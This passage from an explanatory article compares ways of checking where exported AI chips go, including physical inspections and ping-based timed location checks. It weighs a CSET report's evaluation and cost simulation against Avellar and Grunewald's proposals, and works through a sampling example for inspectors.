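CSET's September 2026 report compares the same options by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in the interview that he and his colleagues applied these criteria to five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools, and methods that locate a chip electronically. The last category includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification.

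Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four of CSET's criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald disagree, rating random returns, a form of inspection by mail, as highly effective. The two groups may be weighing different things. Avellar and Grunewald chose methods partly for being quick and cheap to introduce, and say that a method can be valuable even if it can be evaded, while CSET's test is closer to pass or fail.

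Neither signed company statements nor inventory tools are among the two methods that passed CSET's evaluation, yet the bill lists the statements, and Faisal says the final version may accept inventory monitoring. Like the bill, CSET would give companies some freedom at first. It recommends a testing period in which they develop and evaluate their own solutions, after which BIS could either mandate the best or keep the choice open.

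The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Timed replies detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

This lopsided result makes sense because a landmark can check thousands of chips for little more than the cost of checking one, whereas every visit needs people and travel. However, all ten million runs share the structure of one model. They show that the result does not depend on the exact prices or quantities fed into the model, but they cannot show that it describes smugglers correctly.

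The comparison between inspections and timed replies depends most on how often smugglers evade each one. A diverted chip that stops replying is detected only if the regulator treats the silence as a warning and follows up, and a staged warehouse is detected only if the inspector recognizes the replicas. Timed replies would look even better in a model that assumed inspectors are often fooled, and worse in one that assumed smugglers can extract a chip's key or falsely pass the timing test. Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI chips, so a simulation has to assume them.

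CSET is cautious about its own preferred method and says the shortcomings of location checks limit their net value. Feldgoise expects the checks to make smuggling more expensive but thinks how much they would deter is unknowable. CSET also wants physical inspections to follow up any leads, because a failed timed check does not show where a chip has gone.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement, with timed replies as the first line of detection, video as periodic corroboration, and site visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. Timed replies could reduce the number of chips an inspector needs to look for. By the sampling formula, in the earlier example of 10,000 chips with 200 diverted, an inspector choosing at random would need to look for 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If all 200 diverted chips and 5% of the others failed a timed check, the inspector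 could choose from the 690 failures and would need to look for only nine. If half of the others failed, the number would be 75.
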